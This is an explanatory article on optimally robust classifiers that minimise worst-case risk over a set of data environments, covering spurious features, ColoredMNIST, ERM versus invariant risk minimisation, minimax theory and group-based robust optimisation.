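# Optimally robust classifiers: minimising worst-case risk over a set of environments

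## What are environments, risk and spurious features?

An optimally robust classifier is one whose highest expected loss across a stated set of data sources is as low as possible. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a chest X-ray, and returns a label, such as a species or a diagnosis. Developers normally train it on examples from one pool of data and measure its accuracy on new examples from the same pool. The worst-case standard suits classifiers that must also work in places that supplied no training data, such as another hospital or a camera in another country. Classifiers often fail in such places. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the trouble to backgrounds, textures and other incidental features that are correlated with the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

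### Cows, camels and backgrounds

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration, a thought experiment in which someone labels photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A neural network trained on these pictures then fails on easy photographs of cows on sandy beaches, because it reached its low training error with a simple rule that labels green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

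Ordinary training naturally leads to such a rule. It uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the classifier with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data. A correct answer counts the same whether the classifier relied on the animal or the grass. Suppose that 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. The background rule is then right 90% of the time, even if the network has learned nothing about humps. Background colour is also an easy signal, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, and relying on it barely raises the training loss. Arjovsky and colleagues add that a network with more parameters than training examples can fit those examples in many ways, and that training tends towards the simplest fit. A large patch of green makes for a simpler rule than the outline of a cow.

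The story has some basis in real photographs. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran three pictures of cows through a commercial recognition service. The service labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one seaside picture its top five labels included no animal, and for another the nearest label was "mammal". Three pictures, none of them of camels, are only anecdotal evidence, but Beery and colleagues also measured the effect of location using images from 20 camera traps (automatic cameras fixed in one spot) in the American Southwest. Their classifier mislabelled 19.06% of new images from the sites used in training and 41.04% of images from sites it had not seen. The region and the species were the same, and the overall mix of species was similar, so a change of place was enough to double the error.

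Beery and colleagues also cropped the images to the animal, which removed most of the background. The error fell a great deal, to 8.14% at old sites and 19.56% at new ones, but it was still more than twice as high at the new sites. The crops keep a little of the scenery, but lighting and camera angle also change from site to site and probably contribute to the gap. *WildIng* (2026) pairs these photographs with camera-trap images from the Serengeti to test how wildlife classifiers perform when the region changes.

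### Environments and risk

The formal vocabulary starts from the place the data came from. An *environment* is a joint probability distribution $P_e$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. One hospital's scans and diagnoses come from one environment, one camera's pictures and species names from another; a year or an experimental condition can play the same part. Many papers use the word *domain* for the same thing. The *risk* of a classifier $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

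$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is. With the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. Other losses also take account of how confident a prediction was. Computing the risk exactly would require the whole distribution, which nobody has, so ERM instead minimises the average loss over the $n$ available examples.

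The *training environments* supply the training data. They are a subset of *all environments*, the set in which the classifier must work. Arjovsky and colleagues define this larger set very broadly, to include every experimental condition on the variables in question, even hypothetical ones such as environments in which someone has switched off the Sun. A developer with a particular use in mind would choose a narrower set, perhaps the hospitals of one country.

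Pooling and shuffling data makes the training and test sets resemble each other, as the standard theory of learning assumes, but it also discards information about environments. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST combined them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. This removed any record of which patterns hold from writer to writer. Keeping environments separate makes it possible to see how patterns differ between them. For example, 80% of the cow pictures from one country might show green pasture, compared with 90% from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which hints that it may fail in a third.

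*Domain generalisation* is the task of learning from several environments to predict well in environments not seen in training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes it from unsupervised domain adaptation, where the developer has unlabelled inputs from the environment where the model will be used. In domain generalisation the developer has no data from that environment, so something must carry over from the training environments, and each method makes its own assumption about what that is. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call these assumptions untestable, in the same sense as ERM's assumption that training and test data share one distribution.

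### What makes a feature spurious

A feature is *stable* over a set of environments if the label's probabilities given the feature are the same in all of them, and *spurious* if they differ between environments. Grass is spurious if the set includes a country where cows walk the city streets.

Statisticians use the word "spurious" differently. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a review, gives one of the most general definitions of a spurious correlation as a correlation that does not imply causation. This meaning only partly overlaps with the one used here, as an example from *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) shows. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. A statistician would call that correlation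 spurious, but it is also a lasting one, and a model that predicted tides from night light might do fairly well. Night light is therefore a stable feature in the vocabulary used here, as long as the measurements are not taken under street lamps.

A feature can be spurious even when the label causes it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a classifier for collapsed lungs whose training images often showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube to treat a collapsed lung after diagnosing it, so the disease does cause the tube to be there. But the tube is a poor indicator of the disease in patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

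Arjovsky and colleagues connect stability with causation, but the connection depends on their choice of environments. Their set allows interventions on any variable, provided they don't change the expected label given its direct causes. Effects of the label are therefore unreliable predictors across this set, and only its direct causes are reliable. Across a different set, an effect of the label could also be a stable predictor.

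When machine learning papers commit to a definition of "spurious", they mostly use the one based on stability. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on spurious correlations and found that 126 judged correlations by whether they generalise to unseen data, while 12 relied on a causal definition. They criticise the larger group for rarely stating which distributions a model should generalise to. The criticism is fair, because "spurious" has no meaning until someone specifies that set of distributions. Every feature is stable over a single environment, but no feature is stable over all conceivable distributions, since some distribution will break any correlation.

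### An example with a shape cue and a colour cue

A small artificial problem makes these definitions concrete. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The classifier sees two cues, each of which is also +1 or −1:

- The *shape cue* equals $y$ with probability 0.75 in every environment.
- The *colour cue* equals $y$ with probability $p$, and $p$ depends on the environment. Given $y$, colour is independent of shape.

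There are two training environments, with $p$ = 0.9 and $p$ = 0.8, and one test environment, with $p$ = 0.1. Shape is the stable feature and colour the spurious one. Kamath and colleagues study the same construction under the name of two-bit environments. The error rates of the two simplest rules follow directly from the set-up:

| Environment | $p$ | Error of the colour-only rule | Error of the shape-only rule |
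|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Second training environment | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Test environment | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

Suppose we pool equal amounts of data from the two training environments. In the pooled data, colour matches the label with probability 0.85. When colour and shape agree, the best prediction is the label they both indicate. Colour is right and shape wrong with probability 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125, and the reverse has probability 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125, so when they disagree, colour is right about 65% of the time. Predicting from colour alone therefore gives the lowest error on the pooled data, and ERM selects that rule. Its error is 0.15 on the pooled data and 0.90 in the test environment.

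ERM fails in the same way with a loss that takes account of confidence. Kamath and colleagues work through the example with the squared loss, $\tfrac12(\hat y - y)^2$, where the prediction $\hat y$ can be any real number. ERM then predicts about 0.89 when both cues are +1, and about 0.31 in the direction of colour when the cues disagree. Its loss in the test environment is 0.985, which is worse than the loss of 0.5 from always predicting zero. The best predictor that uses shape alone has a loss of 0.375 in all three environments.

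Colour is as informative in the test environment as in the first training environment. A classifier that reversed the colour rule would err only 10% of the time in the test environment. But the direction of the relation has changed, and the only sign of this in the training data is the modest difference between 0.9 and 0.8.

The example also differs from the cow story. An animal's shape settles, in principle, whether it is a cow, so a network that recognised shapes perfectly would beat the background rule on the training pictures too. Grass causes trouble because it is easier to learn and the pictures contain few counterexamples. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that where a perfect classifier exists, ERM can find it, given data from enough environments. In the two-cue problem, however, the shape cue is wrong a quarter of the time. Colour is the better predictor in both training environments,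 and more data from them would only confirm that.

### ColoredMNIST

The two-cue problem is an abstraction of ColoredMNIST, a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues made out of the MNIST digits. They built it in four steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to obtain the final label. This is why digit shape predicts the final label only 75% of the time.
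3. Draw a colour code by flipping the final label with probability 0.1 or 0.2 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour therefore matches the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of cases.
4. Print the digit in red if the code is 1 and in green if it is 0.

The colour is an effect of the label, just as the chest tube is an effect of the diagnosis. Unlike the two-cue problem, the dataset does not provide the shape cue as a separate feature, so a network has to learn from pixels which digits belong in the same class.

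Arjovsky and colleagues compared ERM with their own method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a representation of the input on which one and the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment. As a reference they also trained a network by ERM on greyscale versions of the images, where colour cannot play any part. These are the mean accuracies over ten runs:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
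|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape alone (theoretical) | 75% | 75% |

A pure colour rule would have scored 10% in the test environment, so the ERM network relied mostly on colour. Its training accuracy is a little above the 85% that the best fixed rule achieves on the pool, which suggests that it also memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. IRM's accuracy was more than 16 points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher in the test environment. IRM still did worse than the greyscale network, and Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that its invariance was only approximate.

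These figures from 2019 made ColoredMNIST a standard exercise, and variants of it still appear. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses one that rotates the digits as well as colouring them. IRM's advantage on the dataset, however, depends on how its settings are chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the comparison a year later, holding out each of the three environments in turn and averaging the results, so their numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. When they chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. Choosing the settings on data from the held-out environment raised IRM to 70.2% and ERM to 58.5%. When the reversed environment is held out, using colour improves accuracy on the other two, so a developer who tunes IRM by that accuracy will tend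 to pick settings that undo its effect.

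## How is the optimally robust classifier defined?

An optimally robust classifier $f^*$ solves a minimisation problem with a maximum inside it:

$$f^* \in \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R_e(f)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of classifiers to choose from, $\mathcal{E}$ is the stated set of environments, and $R_e(f)$ is the risk of $f$ in environment $e$. The inner maximum is the *worst-case risk* of $f$, and the outer minimum selects a classifier with the lowest worst-case risk. Over the three environments of the two-cue example, the colour-only rule has a worst-case risk of 0.90 and the shape-only rule 0.25. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) states the goal of domain generalisation with this formula, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) poses the same problem.

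### The parts of the definition

Which classifier is optimally robust depends on the class $\mathcal{F}$. In *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Toyota and Fukumizu (2024) let $\mathcal{F}$ contain all measurable functions, which excludes only functions too irregular to have a well-defined expected loss. A developer usually has a narrower class, such as the functions one neural network architecture can represent. If a network could detect colour but not shape, the colour rule and its reverse would each have a worst-case error of 0.90 over the three environments. The network could not get its worst-case error below 0.50, which it would reach, for example, by always giving the same answer.

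Every classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ also has to predict from the input $x$ alone. If the input included which environment it came from, a classifier could use colour to predict the label in the two training environments and reverse the rule in the test environment. Its worst error would then be 0.20, lower than the shape-only rule's 0.25.

The loss determines how errors count and affects which environment is the worst. An environment with very noisy labels has a high risk under any classifier, so it can determine the maximum even when its risk can barely be reduced. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss a variant that subtracts a baseline $r_e$ from each risk before taking the maximum. One earlier method of this kind uses the variance of the target as its baseline. If the baseline is the lowest risk achievable in each environment, the criterion becomes worst-case *regret* instead of worst-case risk.

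The set $\mathcal{E}$ can be a list of five hospitals, or a description that covers infinitely many environments. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes its set as every target environment consistent with stated assumptions. One of its algorithms estimates a given classifier's risk in the worst of these environments, and another looks for the classifier that minimises that risk. In one simulation, two classifiers that did well on the source data also did well in every compatible environment, while a third had an error of 90% in the worst one.

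With infinitely many environments, there may be no worst one. Suppose $\mathcal{E}$ contains every value of $p$ strictly between 0.1 and 0.9. The colour-only rule's error, $1-p$, gets arbitrarily close to 0.90 but never reaches it. The definition must then use the supremum (the smallest number that no risk exceeds) instead of the maximum. The worst-case risk is still 0.90.

The supremum can also be infinite. Arjovsky and colleagues give a regression example that predicts a quantity $Y$ from one of its causes, $X_1$, and one of its effects, $X_2$. Their environments may set $X_2$ to any value, so any linear predictor that gives weight to $X_2$ has an infinite worst-case squared error. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ with the right coefficient keeps the error finite, but only because they cap the noise in $Y$. Without the cap, every predictor would have an infinite worst-case error, and the criterion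 could not rank them.

A minimiser may also fail to exist. In logistic regression on two classes that a straight line separates perfectly, scaling up the weights always lowers the logarithmic loss, so no finite weights are best and one can only choose a classifier whose risk is close to the limit. A minimiser always exists when inputs and labels take finitely many values and the classifiers are deterministic, because there are finitely many such classifiers.

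The solution also doesn't have to be unique, which is why the formula has "$\in$" instead of "=". In the two-cue problem with $p$ = 0.9 and $p$ = 0.75, the colour-only rule has errors of 0.10 and 0.25, and the shape-only rule has an error of 0.25 in both environments. Both rules are optimally robust because the criterion depends only on the worst-case error. Colour is still clearly the better choice over this set, since it does better in one environment and equally well in the other.

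### From Wald to out-of-distribution risk

Abraham Wald made the minimax criterion a foundation of statistical decision theory in the 1930s and 1940s. In his theory, a statistician chooses a procedure without knowing the true value of a parameter. Each procedure has a risk for each possible value, and a minimax procedure is one whose largest risk is as small as possible. In the definition above, the environment takes the place of the unknown parameter.

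Later statisticians, among them Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good, considered cases of partial knowledge, where the decision maker knows only that the distribution belongs to some set, usually written Γ. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) describes the resulting "Γ-minimax" criterion as a compromise between Bayesian and frequentist decision theory. The criterion reduces to minimising expected loss if Γ contains a single distribution, and becomes more conservative as Γ grows.

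Robust optimisation uses the same structure to choose designs and plans. The planner specifies an "uncertainty set" of values that the unknown quantities might take, then looks for the plan that performs best under the worst of them. When the members of the set are probability distributions, the method is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) write the DRO objective as a supremum of expected loss over an uncertainty set and train neural networks on a version of it. They warn against very broad sets, such as all distributions within some distance of the training distribution, because the resulting model may be optimised for implausible cases. Their own set consists of mixtures of groups in the training data, where each group contains all examples with the same label and the same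 value of a spurious attribute.

Arjovsky and colleagues brought the criterion to the problem of spurious features in 2019. They defined the *out-of-distribution risk* of a predictor as

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R_e(f)$$

The formula is familiar, but it takes the maximum over a much larger set than usual. The robust learning methods that Toyota and Fukumizu review use only the training environments, whereas $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ also includes environments that have supplied no data. They point out that this makes direct minimisation difficult, because the training data alone are not enough to evaluate the maximum.

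### Mixtures of environments

A *mixture* of environments is a weighted average of their distributions. With weights $w_e$ that are non-negative and add up to one, it is $P_w = \sum_e w_e P_e$. To draw an example from it, first pick an environment at random according to the weights, and then draw an example from that environment. The expected loss over both steps is the weighted average of the individual risks:

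$$R_w(f) = \sum_{e} w_e R_e(f)$$

Grünwald and Dawid prove a general version of this property, which makes risk linear in the distribution. The property holds only if the same classifier is used in every environment, as the definition requires.

Because risk is linear, the risk of a mixture of environments is a weighted average of the risks of its components, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Adding every mixture to $\mathcal{E}$ therefore leaves each classifier's worst-case risk unchanged, and so the set of optimally robust classifiers stays the same. Sagawa and colleagues use this fact to replace a supremum over all mixtures of groups with a maximum over the groups.

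If a classifier has an error of at most 5% at each of two hospitals, it also has an error of at most 5% on any mixture of their data. This guarantee does not extend to a third hospital whose data are not such a mixture.

In the two-cue problem, shape has the same relation to the label in every environment, so mixing environments changes only how colour relates to the label. The mixture is another two-cue environment whose $p$ is the weighted average of the original values. Mixtures of the two training environments therefore cover every $p$ from 0.8 to 0.9. The test environment, with $p$ = 0.1, is far outside that range.

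Combinations with negative weights can reach the test environment. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) studies *affine* combinations, whose weights add up to one but may be negative, down to a limit that the developer sets. Weights of −7 on the environment with $p$ = 0.9 and 8 on the one with $p$ = 0.8 give $p$ = −6.3 + 6.4 = 0.1, which is the test environment. The argument about averages no longer applies, because a combination with negative weights can have a higher risk than any of its components. For example, the colour-only rule does far worse in this combination than in either training environment. Some affine combinations are not probability distributions. Swapping the two weights, for instance, gives $p$ = 1.6.

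### The two-cue example under zero-one loss

Linearity is enough to solve the two-cue problem by hand. We start with the set that contains only the two training environments, $p$ = 0.9 and $p$ = 0.8. When $p$ = 0.8, the best policy is to follow colour, as it is on the pooled data, because colour is right and shape wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, while shape is right and colour wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. Following colour gives an error of 1 − 0.8 = 0.20, so no classifier has an error below 0.20 in that environment.

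Every classifier's worst-case error over the pair is then at least 0.20. The colour-only rule reaches this bound, so it is optimally robust. It is also the only solution, since any other rule does worse at $p$ = 0.8. Minimising worst-case error over the training environments thus gives the same rule as ERM, and that rule fails in the test environment.

Adding the test environment, $p$ = 0.1, raises the colour-only rule's worst error to 0.90, while the shape-only rule's stays at 0.25. The lowest achievable errors in the three environments are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, the last from reversing the colour rule. Taken separately, these only show that no classifier can have a worst error below 0.20, so proving that none beats 0.25 requires considering the environments together.

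A mixture gives a stronger bound. Give half the weight to $p$ = 0.9 and half to $p$ = 0.1. In this mixture $p$ = 0.5, so colour matches the label no more often than a coin toss would and carries no information. The best rule there is to follow shape, with an error of 0.25. For any classifier $f$,

$$\max_{e} R_e(f)\ \ge\ \tfrac12 R_{0.9}(f) + \tfrac12 R_{0.1}(f)\ =\ R_{0.5}(f)\ \ge\ 0.25$$

where the subscripts are values of $p$. The shape-only rule attains 0.25 in every environment, so it is optimally robust over the larger set. Any other rule has a higher error in the mixture, which makes this solution unique too.

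The same arithmetic gives the best rule for every possible value of $p$:

| Value of $p$ | Best rule | Its error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | Reversed colour | $p$ |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | Shape | 0.25 |
| 0.75 to 1 | Colour | $1-p$ |

At 0.25 and 0.75 the two neighbouring rules tie.

The table also shows how ERM would behave if it had data from all three environments. Suppose a share $s$ of the pooled examples comes from the test environment and the rest is split equally between the other two. The pooled value of $p$ is then $0.85 - 0.75s$. ERM still picks colour if $s$ is below about 13%, shape if $s$ is between 13% and 80%, and reversed colour if $s$ is above 80%. The optimally robust classifier is the shape-only rule for any proportions, because it depends only on which environments are in the set.

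The optimally robust predictor also depends on the loss. Under the squared loss, the optimally robust predictor over the two training environments is a weighted sum of both cues, with a weight of about 0.35 on shape and 0.49 on colour. It puts less weight on colour than the ERM predictor, whose weights are about 0.29 and 0.60. Its loss in the test environment is 0.834, modestly lower than the ERM predictor's 0.985 but still well above the 0.375 of the best shape-only predictor. Adding the test environment to the set removes the weight on colour, as it does under zero-one loss.

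### A game between a learner and an adversary

The bound of 0.25 came from finding the right mixture. Under certain conditions, a minimax theorem guarantees that such a mixture exists, and a game makes it easier to see why. A learner picks a classifier and an imaginary adversary picks an environment. The learner tries to minimise the resulting risk, while the adversary tries to maximise it. Grünwald and Dawid set up the same kind of game between a "Decision Maker" and "Nature".

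The learner's risk can depend on who moves first. If the learner does, the adversary can respond with the worst environment for the chosen classifier, so the lowest risk the learner can guarantee is the minimum worst-case risk. If the adversary moves first, the learner can fit a classifier to the chosen environment, so the risk is the same or lower. In the example with three environments, it drops from 0.25 to 0.20, because the hardest single environment for a learner who knows the adversary's choice is the one with $p$ = 0.8. But an adversary who can commit to a mixture of environments can choose $p$ = 0.5 and force a risk of 0.25, even when moving first.

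With mixtures allowed, the order of play makes no difference:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R_e(f)\ =\ \max_{w}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \sum_{e} w_e R_e(f)$$

John von Neumann proved the first theorem of this kind in 1928, for two-player zero-sum games in which each player has finitely many options and may choose among them at random. For a finite set of environments, the equation holds under these conditions:

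- The adversary may choose any mixture of the environments.
- The learner's class is convex, so that it contains every blend of any two classifiers in it.
- Risk is a convex function of the classifier, so that a blend never has a higher risk than the corresponding average of the two risks.
- The minima and maxima exist. Otherwise infima and suprema take their place, and the general theorems add continuity conditions.

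A convex loss, such as the squared or the logarithmic loss, satisfies the convexity conditions if the class contains all functions of the input. Labels such as "cow" and "camel" cannot be averaged, so for the zero-one loss the class must instead include *randomised classifiers*, which choose at random between deterministic ones. The risk of a randomised classifier is the average of the risks of its components, so the conditions hold.

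Grünwald and Dawid give precise versions of these conditions. With finitely many outcomes and a bounded loss, the equation holds if the set of distributions is closed and convex. They also require the set of achievable risk profiles to be closed for an optimally robust choice to exist. This set is always closed if the learner has finitely many deterministic options. The two-cue problem meets every condition, since its four possible inputs and two labels allow only 16 deterministic classifiers.

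The mixture $w^*$ that attains the maximum on the right-hand side is the *least favourable mixture*, the one in which the best achievable risk is highest. Write $V$ for the common value of the two sides. Any optimally robust classifier $f^*$ then satisfies

$$V = \min_{f} R_{w^*}(f)\ \le\ R_{w^*}(f^*)\ \le\ \max_{e} R_e(f^*) = V$$

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so every inequality in it is an equality. The optimally robust classifier $f^*$ is therefore optimal for the least favourable mixture, and that mixture gives weight only to environments where $f^*$ has its highest risk. Over the training pair, for example, all the weight is on $p = 0.8$, where the colour-only rule is wrong 20% of the time, so the environment with $p = 0.9$ has no influence on the solution.

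Grünwald and Dawid connect this result with information theory. They call the lowest achievable expected loss under a distribution its *generalised entropy*, which measures how uncertain the outcome remains under the best possible decision. The least favourable mixture has the highest generalised entropy. For a classifier trained on the logarithmic loss, it is the mixture in which the label is most uncertain given the input.

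#### Where the theorem is weaker than it looks

The theorem suggests finding the least favourable mixture and then training an ordinary classifier on it. Under zero-one loss this can fail, because several classifiers may be optimal for that mixture without all being robust. In the example with three environments, every mixture with $p$ between 0.25 and 0.75 is least favourable. At $p$ = 0.75 the colour-only and shape-only rules tie with an error of 0.25. Training on that mixture might well produce the colour-only rule, which errs 90% of the time in the test environment.

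Grünwald and Dawid make the same point with a simpler problem. A decision maker has to guess whether an outcome is 0 or 1, with no information about its probability. The least favourable distribution makes the two outcomes equally likely, and every guess is optimal against it. But only a guess made by tossing a fair coin is robust, because it is wrong half the time whatever the true distribution. A fixed guess is wrong every time if the other outcome is certain. The example also shows why randomisation is among the conditions, because with deterministic guesses alone the two sides of the minimax equation would be 1 and 0.5. With the Brier score, a squared loss for probability forecasts, the optimal choice is also robust, because a forecast of one half is the only optimal choice against the least favourable distribution.

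Even if a neural network's loss is convex in its output, it is not convex in its weights, and averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result. Under some regularity conditions, the model that minimises the worst-case risk over the training environments is a stationary point of some weighted sum of their risks. The gradient of the weighted sum is zero at that point, but the sum is not necessarily at its minimum.

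They use this to argue that robust learning is closely related to ERM, which corresponds to one choice of weights. The two-cue problem supports the argument, because any weighting of the training environments gives a $p$ between 0.8 and 0.9, where the colour-only rule is always best. Changing the weights therefore cannot make the shape-only rule optimal while both environments favour colour.

### How the optimal invariant predictor differs

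*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) defines an object with a similar name, the *optimal invariant predictor*. Its model first draws a label $y$, which is +1 with probability $\eta$ and −1 otherwise, and then draws two kinds of features from Gaussian distributions. The invariant features $z_c$ have mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every environment. The environmental features $z_e$ also depend on the label, but their mean and variance vary between environments. The input is a function of both kinds of features, which can in principle be recovered from it.

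The optimal invariant predictor recovers $z_c$, discards $z_e$, and applies the best classifier for $z_c$. That classifier has a simple form: the log-odds of the label +1 are

$$\frac{2\mu_c^{\top} z_c}{\sigma_c^2} + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

The optimal invariant predictor is the best classifier based on the features its definition permits, and the definition contains no maximum over environments. In the two-cue problem, this predictor is the shape-only rule, whichever values of $p$ are in the set. The optimally robust classifier is the colour-only rule over {0.9, 0.8} and the shape-only rule over {0.9, 0.8, 0.1}. Over the smaller set, the optimal invariant predictor therefore has a worst-case error of 0.25, while the colour-only rule achieves 0.20.

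The two ideas are easy to confuse, partly because Rosenfeld and colleagues first describe their predictor as the one that minimises worst-case risk under arbitrary distribution shift, then formally define it in terms of features. The two descriptions refer to the same predictor only when the set of environments is varied enough.

Optimality and invariance are also separate requirements. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that a representation that discards everything would count as invariant under Arjovsky and colleagues' definition. The same constant answer would then be the best available in every environment, but its error in the two-cue problem is 0.50. The formal definition of the optimal invariant predictor rules this out by requiring the predictor to use all the invariant features.

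Whether a representation is invariant can depend on the loss. Under zero-one loss, a representation that keeps only colour passes the test of Arjovsky and colleagues in the two training environments, because the best final classifier in both predicts the label that the colour indicates. Under logarithmic loss it fails, because the best classifier would predict that label with 90% confidence in one environment and 80% in the other.

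## What do the environments represent when they differ in spurious features?

The definition of an optimally robust classifier does not specify the set $\mathcal{E}$, and the solution depends heavily on it. In the two-cue example, adding the environment with $p$ = 0.1 changed the solution from the colour-only rule to the shape-only rule. Researchers choose the set in four main ways. Some vary only the relation between the label and a nuisance, some divide the data into groups, some allow interventions on a causal model, and some use existing sources of data, such as different hospitals or cameras.

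### Families in which only the nuisance relation varies

A *nuisance* is a variable, such as the background of a photograph, that affects the input and correlates with the label although the classifier is not supposed to detect it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, define a *nuisance-varying family* as a set of distributions over the label $y$, the nuisance $z$ and the input $x$ with the form

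$$p_D(y,z,x) = p(y)\,p_D(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid z,y)$$

The index $D$ stands for the environment and appears only in the middle factor. Their example is a classifier for cows and penguins. The share of cows and the way a cow on snow looks are the same in every environment, but the proportion of cows that stand on snow can change. Every background must have some chance of appearing with each animal, so every environment has some penguins on grass. They prove a minimax result for such families, under further conditions.

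The two-cue problem fits this form, with colour as the nuisance. The full family is a little larger than the one used so far, because colour may match the two labels at different rates. For example, the colour cue could be +1 for 90% of the positive examples and also for 90% of the negative ones, so that it carries no information about the label.

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) uses an even simpler set of environments, indexed by a single number $\theta$ between −1 and 1. The input is Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c + y\theta\mu_s$, where $\mu_c$ is a core signal and $\mu_s$ a spurious one. The spurious signal has full strength at $\theta$ = 1, vanishes at 0 and is fully reversed at −1. In the two-cue problem, $2p-1$ corresponds to $\theta$, so the training environments are at 0.8 and 0.6 and the test environment is at −0.8.

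Even when $p(x\mid z,y)$ is held fixed, one feature can mix the label with the nuisance, so the input does not divide neatly into stable and spurious features. In an example from Puli and colleagues, the label $y$ is a number and the nuisance $z$ is centred on $ay$, where $a$ depends on the environment. The feature $x_1$ is centred on $y-z$, and $x_2$ on $y+z$. For a given label, $x_1$ is therefore centred on $(1-a)y$ and $x_2$ on $(1+a)y$, so $x_1$ tends to rise with the label when $a$ = 0 and to fall with it when $a$ = 2. The nuisance cancels in the sum $x_1+x_2$, which is centred on $2y$ in every environment. A model fitted to both features at $a$ = 1 does worse at $a$ = −1 than one that ignores the input.

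A later version of the definition, in *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022), explicitly includes *semantic features* $x^*$, whose joint distribution with the label is the same in every environment. In the two-cue problem, $x^*$ is the cue given by the animal's shape. This version also assumes that the nuisance depends only on the label, not on the semantic features. That assumption would fail if a breed of cow with a distinctive shape grazed only in the mountains.

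### Groups of label and attribute

Sagawa and colleagues build their environments from groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute. Their Waterbirds dataset places photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. In a collection of celebrity portraits, where the label is hair colour and the attribute is gender, blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples.

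The attribute can also be textual. In a third task, the classifier predicts whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Crowdworkers wrote many of the contradictions with words such as "never" and "nothing", so the attribute is the presence of a negation word. Three labels and two attribute values make six groups.

Nobody would deploy a classifier in a single group, because all the group's examples share one label and a classifier that always gave that label would make no mistakes. Group membership reveals the label, so Sagawa and colleagues use it in training but don't give it to the classifier as an input. The groups are useful because mixing them in different proportions produces more realistic environments.

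Mixing groups leaves the distribution of inputs within each group unchanged, as in a nuisance-varying family whose nuisance is the attribute. But the mixture weights are unrestricted, so mixtures can change how often each label occurs as well as how labels relate to the attribute. A nuisance-varying family contains only the mixtures that keep the original label frequencies.

### Interventions on a causal model

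A *structural equation model* describes each variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations, and each permitted intervention produces an environment. Arjovsky and colleagues permit an intervention only if it creates no causal loops, leaves the expected label given its direct causes unchanged, and keeps the label's noise within a finite range.

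Earlier work kept the label's equation entirely fixed. Arjovsky and colleagues let its noise vary because noise levels differ in real problems and, in their setting, do not affect the best prediction rule. If the label has only two values, the noise cannot change while the expected label stays fixed, because the expected label determines the probability of each value.

In ColoredMNIST, the digit helps determine the label, and the label determines the colour. An intervention can replace the colouring rule with any other, including one that prints every digit in red. It can also change how often each digit appears. But it can't change the 25% chance that the label disagrees with the digit.

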